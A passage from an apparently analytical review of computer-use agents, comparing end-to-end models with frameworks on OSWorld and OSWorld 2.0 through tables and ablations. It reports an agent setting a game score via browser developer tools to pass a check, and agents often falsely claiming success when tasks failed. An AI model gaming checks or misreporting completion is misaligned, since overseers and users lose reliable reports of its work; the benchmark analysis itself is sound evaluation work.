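| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8% | 67.1% |

The separate models scored 3.9 points lower on average, a relative drop of 5.63%. However, they skipped the final training stage, in which planner and executor learn to work together, and this could account for some or all of the difference. The tasks also involve no pointing, so the comparison doesn't test whether learning to click would interfere with learning to plan.

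PilotRL does show a sign of interference. When Lu and colleagues applied the rewards from all three stages at once, the single model's average fell from 69.6% to 67.3%, which they attribute to conflicting training signals. That was still above the separate models' average of 65.7%, and teaching the skills in sequence avoided the loss without splitting the model.

A single model can also learn planning and grounding together by practicing in live apps. ClawGUI-RL, the training part of Tang and colleagues' ClawGUI software, trains one 2-billion-parameter model on 64 Android emulators at a time. On the 117 screen-only tasks of MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, the model's success rate rose from 11.1% (13 tasks) to 17.1% (20 tasks). It reached 14.5% when rewarded only at the end of each attempt, so adding step-by-step rewards gained about three tasks. Step rewards also improved Apple's agent on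 two of its three benchmarks, but they can evidently help without a frozen grounding model.

Frameworks scored far higher on the same MobileWorld tasks, at 48–56%, but their planners were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Tang and colleagues say these scores aren't directly comparable with those of small trained models. A proper test would compare a single model with a separate planner and grounder of the same total size, starting both from the same model and giving them the same practice in live software, but none of these papers does this.

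### Looking for interference inside the network

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction, computed from the gradient, that most improves performance on the current examples. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposed that training one network on several tasks together often works poorly because the tasks' gradients point in conflicting directions.

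Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, looked for such a conflict in text agents that reason and call tools such as a search engine. They trained versions of a model on only the reasoning, only the tool calls, or both, and sampled 50 answers per question from each. If $z$ is the log-odds of a correct answer, their equations imply that the interaction between the two skills is

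$$\lambda = z_{both} - z_{reasoning} - z_{tools} + z_{untrained}$$

They found $\lambda$ was negative for most questions and describe this as interference, but a negative value can also mean diminishing returns. Suppose the untrained model answers a question correctly half the time, each specialist 90% of the time and the jointly trained model 95%. Then $\lambda$ is about −1.5, even though the jointly trained model did best. The negative values were concentrated on questions that either specialist could already answer, which is where diminishing returns would appear.

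Li and colleagues also found that the gradients for reasoning and tool calls were almost at right angles. That isn't the same as pulling in opposite directions. If $g_r$ and $g_a$ are the two gradients and they are exactly perpendicular, then

$$g_r \cdot (g_r + g_a) = |g_r|^2 > 0$$

so a small step in the combined direction still improves both skills. If the gradients are equally long, each skill makes about 71% of the progress that it would from a step of the same length devoted to it alone. Joint training would be slower, but it wouldn't undo what the model had learned.

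Their strongest evidence comes from a practical test in which they froze the original model and added two small sets of trainable parameters, one for reasoning and one for tool calls. Across 13 benchmarks, this beat ordinary joint training and came close to using two separate models. Further tests suggested that the extra parameters alone didn't explain the gain. If separate parameters also work for planning and clicking, developers could avoid the conflict and keep an end-to-end agent, because one model would still have the instruction and history when it chose where to click.

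*Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar interference in models that handle both images and text. A model trained on several skills at once performed worse than separate experts, although the gap narrowed towards the end of training. Neither study trained a computer-use agent, so direct evidence of gradient conflict between planning and grounding is still missing.

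### When thinking spoils the click

Two papers give more direct evidence on a narrower question, whether written reasoning makes a model worse at pointing. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (2025) compared ordinary and reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude. When the models had to draw a box around the target, reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy by 28.7% and Claude's by 16.1%. When they had to give a centre point, Gemini's accuracy fell by about as much, but Claude's rose by 8.6%, so the harm depends on the model and the answer format. *UI-AGILE* (2025) found a trade-off in training, where models that skipped reasoning pointed slightly better but were much worse at the wider work of an agent.

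In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to long reasoning. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 81,000 steps with long reasoning included reduced its pointing accuracy substantially, while training on the actions from the same steps without the reasoning reduced it only slightly. Accuracy was also lower when a model's answer was longer, especially beyond 250 tokens, though this may be because harder screens prompt longer answers.

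A likely cause is that coordinates make up too little of the training signal. The reasoning in this dataset averages 210 tokens per step. If the action takes another 30 tokens and the coordinates 10, the coordinates are only 4% of the tokens the model learns to reproduce. Yang and colleagues therefore give more weight to action and coordinate tokens, and mix in examples without reasoning. In this example, counting each coordinate token ten times would raise the coordinates' share to 29%.

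With this method and further reinforcement learning, GUI-Libra's 4- and 8-billion-parameter models each improved by more than 12 points on AndroidWorld. A framework can keep long reasoning from making clicks less accurate by passing the grounding model only a short plan. GUI-Libra's training aims to do the same within one model.

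## Claude alone and Claude inside a framework

By 2026, models were doing several jobs that frameworks used to do. Claude supplies its own click coordinates, revises its plan as it works, and can write code if a developer gives it a command line. If a framework still raises Claude's score, it must be adding something else, and comparing the same version of Claude alone and inside a framework helps to show what that is.

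### Five versions of Claude

The table lists OSWorld-Verified scores for Claude alone and Claude inside a framework. Most come from Yutori's copy of the official results, which includes frameworks from UiPath, Lenovo (HIPPO) and Pointer. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adds results for VLAA-GUI, a university-led framework. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the newest framework, an agent built on Huawei's openJiuwen software. Every framework listed made one rollout per task, with a limit of 100 steps.

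| Model | Alone | Framework | In the framework | Difference (points) | Framework can run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Agent S3 | 66.0% | −0.3 | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | UiPath | 67.1% | +0.8 | No |
| Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | HIPPO | 74.5% | +8.2 | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | VLAA-GUI | 76.3% | +10.0 | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | VLAA-GUI | 71.7% | −0.4 | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | Pointer | 81.5% | +9.4 | Yes |
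| Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | VLAA-GUI | 77.5% | +4.8 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | 82.8% | Pointer | 83.6% | +0.8 | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 83.4% | openJiuwen | 93.5% | +10.1 | Yes |

The scores for Claude alone are the less reliable half of this table. The official results cover only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, both with 100 steps, one rollout and no coding actions. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a site that collects published scores, and has no verified entry to check it against. Steel.dev cites Anthropic as the source for the Opus 4.6 score, and the 82.8% for Opus 4.7 comes from gentic.news. But the researchers who ran command-line agents inside OSWorld listed Opus 4.7 at 78.0%, so Pointer's gain with that model could be anything from 0.8 to 5.6 points.

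Opus 4.5 is the most informative case because four frameworks used it. UiPath's agent, which can't run code, added less than a point to the model's score. The other three can run code. HIPPO and VLAA-GUI added 8 and 10 points, but Agent S3 added nothing over five runs. Neither a framework nor access to code guarantees a gain, so the gain must depend on other details of the framework.

HIPPO's results suggest that some of those details concern particular programs. HIPPO beat Agent S3 by 8.5 points overall when both used the same model. In the breakdown by Han and colleagues, HIPPO scored 95.9% on the 49 tasks in VS Code and GIMP, while Agent S3 scored 58.4%. Those tasks are about a seventh of the benchmark but account for about 60% of HIPPO's lead. On office tasks, HIPPO did slightly worse than Agent S3.

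The two results for Sonnet 4.6 seem to conflict, since Pointer added 9.4 points and VLAA-GUI added nothing. Much of Pointer's lead may have reflected weaknesses in the harness used to test the model alone. Anthropic later revised its own harness and reported 78.5% for the same model, which would cut Pointer's lead to 3 points.

Han and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison within their own software. Sonnet 4.6 with a separate coding agent and a separate grounding model scored 69.2%, and adding VLAA-GUI's other modules raised this to 71.7%. The 2.5-point gain could be noise. The full system did about as well as Claude using Anthropic's own tools, which let it crop the screen to see small targets. Adding a coding agent alone evidently didn't put Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Claude with those tools, although replacing Claude's own pointing with another model's may have lowered its score.

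### What openJiuwen puts around Claude

openJiuwen's 10.1-point gain is the largest in the table, and the model is Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The two are easy to confuse here because Opus 4.8 also has a reported score of 83.4%, according to Vellum, a software company's blog.

Yu and colleagues didn't train Claude further. In their main loop, one model chooses every action, whether a click or a shell command, and the harness does three other jobs. The earlier household budget example, in which the agent has to change the March rent to 450 and save the file, shows how the jobs fit together.

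Before anything on the computer is changed, the harness records the installed programs and their versions, the open windows, the files on the desktop and the date. Then a separate pass, which the developers call the gate, uses up to 20 model calls to inspect the computer with read-only tools. It would check that the budget file exists and load a written guide to LibreOffice Calc. If the gate finds that the task is impossible, it can end the run, but it must supply both evidence and a reason. Otherwise it passes its notes to the main agent.

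When the gate quotes a rule, the harness replaces the quotation with the whole paragraph it came from, because summaries often omit a rule's conditions. For example, "don't edit the image with other programs" may apply only when the user wants the work done in the image editor, and a short quotation loses that condition.

The second job is to control what Claude sees at each step. In slightly simplified form, its input at step $t$ is

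$$c_t = [\,P,\; E,\; K,\; Q,\; b,\; h_t,\; n_t\,]$$

Here $P$ is the standing instructions, $E$ the record of the machine, $K$ the guides to the programs, $Q$ the user's request and $b$ the gate's notes. The history $h_t$ keeps every action but only the last three screenshots. The temporary notices $n_t$ come last and are removed after the current step. They repeat the gate's findings at the end of the input because language models tend to neglect the middle of a long one.

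The notices also include information that screenshots don't show. The harness counts the clicks and keystrokes left in the budget and the edits in each window since the last save. It adds a reminder after six unsaved edits and another after eight looks in a row without an action. If the same command fails in the same way three times, Claude gets advice to try something else. After six such failures, the harness blocks the command.

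The third job follows each action. Claude names the window it wants to click in and gives coordinates in a full-resolution picture of that window, so neither Claude nor the harness has to convert between image sizes. The harness sends the click only if it can bring the window to the front. It then reports whether it delivered the click and attaches a new picture taken 0.8 seconds later. In the budget example, the new picture would show that Claude had selected C5 by mistake. The other likely error is that a format dialog is still open and the file still contains the old rent. Reading the saved file from disk would reveal that error.

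These safeguards have gaps. The harness doesn't detect a save made through a menu, and it treats two failed commands as different if their arguments differ at all. The gate is instructed to use its shell only for reading, but nothing prevents it from writing. The harness checks that the gate has supplied evidence, but not whether the evidence is correct.

### How much each part contributes

Yu and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran each version once, on tasks where they expected that part to matter.

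| Part removed | Tasks tested | Full score | Score without it | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before acting | 50 (operating system, GIMP) | 50.0 | 47.0 | 6.0 |
| State tracking, with only the latest screenshot kept | 93 (several applications) | 83.2 | 77.1 | 6.6 |
| State tracking, with every screenshot kept | 93 (several applications) | 83.2 | 78.1 | 5.5 |
| Report after each action | 49 (Writer, GIMP) | 49.0 | 47.0 | 4.1 |

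Scores are in tasks, with partial credit on some of them. Each loss is small enough that chance could explain it. The evidence is best for state tracking, since two runs without it each lost more than five tasks. Keeping only one screenshot was about as bad as keeping all of them. With one, Claude could no longer see the spreadsheet once it switched to the document, and with all of them it had to work out which of up to 112 images showed the current screen. But both runs also removed the counts, reminders and repeated notes, so they can't show how much the three-screenshot limit contributed.

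The gate helped on tasks that were possible, which its designers hadn't expected. Without it, Claude recognised all 14 impossible tasks among the 50 but failed three possible ones. In one, it wrongly concluded that GIMP couldn't convert a camera file. In the other two, it missed conventions stated in openJiuwen's written guides, such as that "the current directory" means the directory of the open terminal.

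Removing the report after each action mostly raised costs. Neither of the two lost tasks failed because Claude hadn't checked its work. In GIMP, Claude requested a screenshot 195 times instead of 61, which raised the estimated cost of the 26 tasks from $31 to $48. Opus 5 apparently checks its work already, and the automatic screenshot means it doesn't have to request one.

These tests leave much of the 10.1-point lead unexplained. Of the 24 operating-system tasks, Anthropic's entry passed 19, openJiuwen without the gate passed 22, and the full system passed all 24. On tasks with several applications, removing state tracking roughly halved the lead over Anthropic's entry.

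Some of the remaining gain may come from code. Anthropic's entry had no coding actions, while openJiuwen could run shell commands and read or edit files, and none of these counted toward its 100 steps. The gains fit this explanation fairly well. Tasks with several applications and tasks in the slide editor Impress account for more than half of the improvement, and both involve files that a script can edit or inspect. In Chrome, where a script can do less, openJiuwen gained only 0.1 points. But openJiuwen also reads saved files when it checks its work, so this pattern doesn't show whether the gains came from code or from checking. Testing Opus 5 with only a shell added would help separate the two, but the paper doesn't include that test.

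The lead is much larger than chance would explain, even with one run on each side. An outdated harness probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lower score either, because Claude Fable 5, which joined the board on the same day, scored 86.0% there and 85.0% in Anthropic's own tests.

### No separate grounding model

openJiuwen doesn't use a planner-grounder split. The same Claude that reads the request and the history also chooses the coordinates, so its main loop fits the definition of an end-to-end agent. It counts as a framework because of the gate and the controls around that loop. A score of 93.5%, higher than that of any earlier framework, shows that an agent doesn't need a second model for grounding to do well on OSWorld.

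Yu and colleagues didn't try a separate grounding model with Claude, so their result doesn't show that one would have made it worse. Other frameworks suggest that the choice of grounding model now makes little difference. VLAA-GUI with Opus 4.5 scored 74.9% with one grounding model and 76.3% with another. *OS-Symphony* tested four with the same open planner, Qwen3-VL-32B, and the scores all fell between 43.9% and 46.9%. In 2025, by contrast, GPT-4o gained either 1.5 or 9.6 points, depending on the grounding model.

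OS-Symphony identifies the handover between its two models as a limitation. The planner can't describe some targets, such as the boundary between two parts of a screen, precisely enough in words. The paper argues that future systems should include end-to-end agents to avoid this handover.

### Stopping, recovering and searching

VLAA-GUI addresses two failures that better clicking doesn't fix. Agents stop before they have finished, and they repeat actions that aren't working. To prevent early stopping, it turns the user's request into a list of visible conditions, such as "the slide number is red" and "the file is saved". When the agent reports that all of them are met, a second model call reviews the request, the screen and the recent steps, and can reject the claim.

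In one example, the user wanted a barely visible slide number changed to red. The agent edited one slide template and declared the task done. The reviewer rejected this because the number was still gray. A search for instructions then showed that a presentation can have several templates, and the agent fixed the second one. When the agent again said it was done, the reviewer rejected the claim because the agent still hadn't saved the file.

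The module for repeated actions has three levels. If the same action produces no visible change twice, the agent has to switch methods, perhaps from a click to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times, the agent has to change its approach. After every action, a separate model call reads the recent steps and can forbid an action that the agent keeps trying. The third module, search, gets written instructions from a Gemini model with web access.

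Han and colleagues removed each module in turn. They used Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on OSWorld, and only Gemini 3 Flash on WindowsAgentArena's 154 tasks.

| Version | Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld, 100 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld, 100 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld, 50 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, Windows, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 71.7% | 68.8% | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| Without the completion check | 68.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 51.3% |
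| Without the loop breaker | 71.6% | 67.0% | 58.9% | 52.6% |
| Without search | 70.0% | 65.8% | 62.5% | 49.4% |

On OSWorld, no module changed the score by more than about 4 points. Loop breaking had no measurable effect on Sonnet 4.6, which rarely got stuck. With 50 steps, Gemini 3 Flash did better without the completion check, probably because checking uses up steps. On 60 OSWorld tasks, adding only the completion check raised the average number of actions per task from 17 to 27 and tripled the number of model calls.

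The modules together seem to have helped the weaker model more. They raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12.1 points on those 60 tasks, from 65.1% to 77.2%, while Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.5 points on the full benchmark. The comparison is rough because a stronger Gemini model wrote the code and did the searching in the smaller test.

The completion check reduced Sonnet 4.6's false claims of success only from 105 to 91 out of 361 tasks, and 92% of the tasks the model failed still ended with such a claim. The reviewer runs on the same model and may make the same mistakes, and the screen can look correct when the saved file is wrong. openJiuwen reads saved files directly, which should help catch wrong files, though no test has isolated the effect.

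### Stored state and extra search

Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested harness modules more systematically in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*. They wrote each module as a short document of instructions and added it to the same basic agent, built on gpt-5.4-mini. They don't state how many OSWorld tasks they used, but every score matches a whole number of tasks out of 36, as the last column shows.

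| Module added | OSWorld score | Tasks passed, if there were 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 16 |
| Stored state | 58.3% | 21 |
| Separate verifier | 52.8% | 19 |
| Retrying after reflecting on a failure | 52.8% | 19 |
| Free-form notes | 50.0% | 18 |
| Written evidence before answering | 47.2% | 17 |
| Search over several candidates | 47.2% | 17 |
| Flexible use of extra agents | 47.2% | 17 |
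| Compressed history | 36.1% | 13 |

With stored state, the agent writes its task, progress and results to named files, which later model calls reopen. The gain of 13.9 points is the most promising result in the table, but it probably amounts to only five tasks. If this agent varied between runs as much as Agent S3 did, the difference between two runs on 36 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The gain is about twice that, but it is the largest from eight modules, and testing that many makes a lucky result more likely.

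But the result agrees with other evidence. Stored state also raised scores on software repair by 2.6 points, whereas compressing the history lowered scores on both benchmarks. openJiuwen never summarises its history and removes only old screenshots and the text that came with them. OS-Symphony has a module that keeps screenshots from important moments throughout a task, which raised its score with GPT-5 Mini from 54.4% to 58.1%. When the module could draw on only the last few steps, OS-Symphony did no better than without it. The benefit seems to come from keeping exact details available, since a summary can drop the one cell reference or file name that the agent needs.

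The one extra task solved with search is well within noise, and the agent hardly used the search module. Its instructions called for up to five candidates, but the average number of agent calls per OSWorld task rose only from 1.08 to 1.33. The test therefore can't show whether search would help an agent that used it more, as Agent S3 did with its ten rollouts.

### Rules written after failures

A developer who studies failed OSWorld tasks and writes a rule for each one will raise the agent's score, whether or not the agent becomes more useful. This may have happened with openJiuwen. Its instructions include about two dozen rules for working across applications, and Yu and colleagues say that most of the system's rules respond to a failure they had observed. Its lead over Anthropic's entry is about 37 tasks, which the rules could explain if each one fixed one or two tasks. None of the ablations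 removed the rules, so nobody knows how many tasks they affected.

The two operating-system tasks that Claude lost without the gate show how hard it is to separate generally useful rules from rules that fit the benchmark. The rule that "the current directory" means the terminal's directory is sensible advice, but it also matches the grading script. Under another rule, the agent must declare a task impossible if the requested program lacks the feature, even if a script could produce the same result. This suits OSWorld's impossible tasks. Yu and colleagues defend the rule as honest because the user asked for something the program can't do, but some users would surely prefer the script.

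Yu and colleagues wrote the rules in general terms, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The obvious test is to run the unchanged agent on tasks that weren't used to develop it, but they report results only on OSWorld-Verified.

Other frameworks have passed at least an easier version of that test. VLAA-GUI's loop breaker used the same thresholds on Windows, where removing any one of the three modules lowered the score by 5 to 11 points, more than on OSWorld. OS-Symphony raised the score of the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B by 13.6 points on WindowsAgentArena, close to its 14.5-point gain on OSWorld. But WindowsAgentArena closely follows OSWorld's design, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

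*StateAct* compares Claude Opus 4.8 with and without its framework on OSWorld 2.0, a harder benchmark with much longer tasks. The framework raised the share of tasks completed from 20.6% to 26.9%, at about a ninth of the cost per task.

A harness can also fit one model too closely. Pan and colleagues ran gpt-5.4-mini in a harness that an automatic method had tuned for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored 36.0% with this harness and 57.3% with the same strategy written as ordinary instructions. The harness required the agent to call a completion tool twice, but GPT often wrote "DONE" instead of making the second call, so the harness kept the run going. In 21 of the 89 runs, the agent had already solved the task when time ran out.

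Training, like a framework, can fit an agent to a benchmark. According to Steel.dev, OSAgent's developers trained it by reinforcement learning on OSWorld's own virtual machines. A developer can read a harness's rules and delete the suspicious ones, but doing the same with a trained network is much harder.

### Whether models will take over these jobs

If models learn to check their work, remember their progress and recover from errors, frameworks should add less and less. The UI-TARS developers predicted this in January 2025. Han and colleagues suggest speeding this up by training a single model on the successful runs that a framework has checked.

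OS-Symphony gives some support for the prediction. With 50 steps, it improved both versions of Qwen3-VL-32B:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-32B | Alone | In OS-Symphony | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 32.4% | 46.9% | +14.5 |
| With reasoning | 41.0% | 50.2% | +9.2 |

The model that already reasoned before acting gained less from the framework, which is consistent with the framework providing some of the same reasoning. Training the reasoning version helped more than the framework did. The trained model, EvoCUA-32B, scored 56.7% with the same step budget.

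The openJiuwen ablations also suggest that Claude has already learned to do some of these jobs itself. It still recognised every impossible task when the gate was removed, and it looked at the screen on its own when screenshots were no longer automatic.

However, the gains from frameworks haven't declined steadily as Claude has improved. Opus 5 gained 10.1 points from openJiuwen, while the older Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from VLAA-GUI. Because the frameworks differ, these results can't establish a trend in either direction. Running openJiuwen on several generations of Claude would show whether there is one, but Yu and colleagues tested only Opus 5.

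A model can learn in training to look for an open dialog or to save more often, but it can't learn in advance which version of GIMP is on a particular computer or how many steps a developer has allowed. Software has to supply that information or let the model look it up. That software could be part of the model developer's own harness. Sonnet 4.6 gained 6.4 points when Anthropic revised its harness, which suggests that this work has already begun to move there.

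## OSWorld 2.0: what goes wrong on tasks that take hours

Most of the scores so far come from OSWorld tasks that take a person about two minutes. On those tasks, a framework is still slightly ahead in Yutori's copy of the August 2026 results. Longer tasks have not widened that lead so far, though they might be expected to, because they give an agent more to remember and check, and many frameworks add memory and checking.

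### Tasks and scoring

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark of longer tasks that XLANG Lab released in June. Its 108 tasks include filing an expense claim, editing a video and rebuilding a bracket from an engineering drawing. They take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task.

OSWorld 2.0 uses its own hosted copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat sites, so that every run starts from the same state. In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In six, the agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask a simulated user about it.

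Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Full completion, as Epoch AI explains, requires all of a task's checkpoints to pass, so an agent that meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints earns a partial score of 96% but doesn't complete the task. If checkpoints were independent, an agent would need to pass each one about 97.5% of the time to complete half of its tasks:

$$0.975^{27} \approx 0.50$$

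In practice, checkpoints in the same task tend to pass or fail together. The best agent in the June paper had a partial score of 54.8%. If checkpoints were independent, it would have completed almost no tasks, but it completed 20.6% of tasks and did badly on others.

### Booking four vaccinations

Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) describes one task in detail. An email lists the vaccinations a patient needs, and a scanned record shows the ones already given. The agent has to book the missing ones on a website, within limits on price, distance and date.

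The requirements include a rule for hepatitis B. The third dose must come at least 16 weeks after the first and at least 8 weeks after the second. The record shows three doses, with gaps of 70 and 40 days:

$$70 + 40 = 110 < 112 \qquad 40 < 56$$

The third dose was two days too early under one part of the rule and 16 days too early under the other. The patient therefore needs another dose, which brings the number of bookings to four. The agent has to combine a rule from one document with dates from another, enter the patient's details in four forms, and compare the confirmations with the original record.

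Claude Opus 4.7 counted three doses, marked hepatitis B as complete and made only three bookings, for a score of 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero. It typed the patient's name from memory as "Jennifer" when the record had "Jeniffer", and didn't catch the difference on the confirmation page. Simular's own framework, Sai, got full marks. It kept the patient's details as data in a program, worked out the intervals, and reread all four confirmations before it finished.

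Simular chose this example to promote its product, and the Claude model in it was already two versions old, so the example is weak evidence about which agent is better. It still shows how an agent can fail a long task without misplacing a click.

### A low start and a fast rise

In the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks, and MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6 completed 4.6% each. Scores fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

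By early October, the best completion rate had more than doubled. The table combines results from Simular, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Steel.dev's tracker and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

| Agent | Completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, benchmark developers' run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's run |
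| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.6% | Anthropic's five-run average |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2% | August release, offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | OSWorld 2.1, according to Simular |
| Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular's August result |
| Sai | 41.7% | 77.3% | OSWorld 2.1, Simular's result |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks only |
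| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | August release, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with modified tasks and grading |

Smaller developers improved quickly too. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash completed 26.9% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's results, almost six times as many as M3 had.

Some of the rise comes from changes to the benchmark. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at maximum reasoning effort, with completion rates that differ by 12.9 points. Simular links the higher result to the newer release, OSWorld 2.1, so the gap is probably due more to the benchmark update than to any change in the model.

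### Sai against single models

Sai combines several general and specialised models, using separate ones to locate screen elements, reason and verify results. It writes its plans as code in Simular's own scripting language. The program's variables hold important information for the whole task, so a model doesn't have to keep it in context.

In August, Sai's partial score was 2.4 points above Anthropic's figure for Opus 5. But Sai completed 28.25% of the tasks, while Opus 5 completed 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run, a difference of about three tasks. With 108 tasks and a completion rate near 30%, the formula for run-to-run variation gives a standard deviation of at most 4.4 points for a single run, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

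On OSWorld 2.1, Opus 5 was slightly ahead of Sai on both measures. Simular describes the two as on par in its October update, despite the title of its announcement.

Sai's advantage was clearer on cost. In August it cost $15.70 per task, compared with $23.70 for Opus 5, partly because it took more actions per model call and used cheaper models where it could. Simular doesn't name those models, so it's hard to tell how much the framework contributes to the score. It contributes a lot if weaker models handle most of each task, but only saves money if Opus 5 does.

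Frameworks compare better when the underlying model is known. StateAct's gain with Opus 4.8 on this benchmark is about seven more completed tasks. A framework can therefore still help a given model on long tasks, even though the best frameworks no longer clearly beat the best single models.

Small end-to-end models can also do well. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists a partial score of 65.2% for the company's 27-billion-parameter model, Navigator n2, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 62.7%. Yutori supplied the Navigator n2 result itself.

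### Why the scores don't form a ranking

The table lists four partial scores for Opus 5, from 68.3% to 77.7%. That spread is wider than most of the differences between the leading agents.

Yuan and colleagues tell users to compare results only within one official release, because a change to a task, a website or a virtual machine can change the scores. One task requires the agent to reach a target score in Chrome's dinosaur game. According to Simular, Opus 4.7 used the browser's developer tools to set the score to 150. An older check accepted this, but the current one gives zero to any run that uses those tools.

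OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra only on tasks that work without internet access. Opus 5 has a score on the same subset, so Astra's 2.4-point lead there is one of the fairer comparisons in the table. The lead is small, though, and OpenAI reports the best score across reasoning effort settings. Google's figure for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs, so it is probably slightly too high.

The choice of grader probably matters less than the release or subset. Model-based checks account for only 11.5% of the total score. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the official grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with people on 98.6% of those points, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 96.9%. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to grade Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 grades about as well as Opus 4.6, switching graders should move the partial score by no more than about half a point. It could affect full completion more, because one rejected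 checkpoint is enough to fail a task.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest partial score in the table, but Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading for that run. The table doesn't include the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no score for either on 5 December 2026, and Steel.dev's tracker had none in late November.

### Several actions at once

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether a model does better when it can send several actions before it sees the next screenshot. This is called batching. They ran two Claude models both ways, with a limit of 500 steps:

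| Model | Actions per step | Completed | Partial score | Actions per task | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | 190.5 | $76.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 481.8 | 103 | $72.4 |
| Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | 318.4 | $35.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597.1 | 160.7 | $33.6 |

Batching raised Opus 4.8's partial score by 5.5 points but left Opus 4.7's unchanged. Opus 4.8 completed about two more tasks and Opus 4.7 four or five more, but these gains are small enough that they may be due to chance.

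Batching actions cut the number of steps roughly in half, but both models took many more actions, and their costs fell by only about 5%. The time saved could matter to users, because each step requires another model call. The risk is that later actions in a batch run even if an earlier one has failed or the screen has changed.

Batching actions also makes step budgets harder to compare. GPT-5.5 always batches its actions. With 150 steps, it had a partial score of 46.7%, compared with 20.3% for Opus 4.7 taking one action at a time. With 500 steps, their scores were nearly the same, at 49.5% and 49.1%.

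### Lost constraints and missed messages

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agents' main problems are forgetting requirements, missing information that arrives during the task, guessing when they should ask the user, and finishing without checking their work. Operating the interface and writing code are smaller problems.

A purchase-order task illustrates several of these failures. A manager posts budget limits and approved suppliers in a team chat. While the agent works, new messages make an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. An agent that keeps to its first plan will fill in the form wrongly even if it carries out every action correctly.

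GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed this task. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval recorded in another system.

Many tasks require agents to combine sources (43% of tasks), find information that the instruction doesn't mention (40%), or keep track of many items (40%). Mid-task messages appear in only 9% of tasks, so they can't explain most failures.

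The researchers also labelled what happened in every run by four of the models. The labels overlap, and an agent could have a problem without failing because of it:

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result not exactly as required | 85.2% | 84.3% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| Stopped too early or wrongly claimed success | 83.3% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
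| Repeated attempts without progress | 56.5% | 90.7% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| Planning errors or drift from the goal | 48.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% | 81.5% |
| Trouble reading or using the screen | 20.4% | 46.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Ran out of steps or time | 0.9% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 31.5% |

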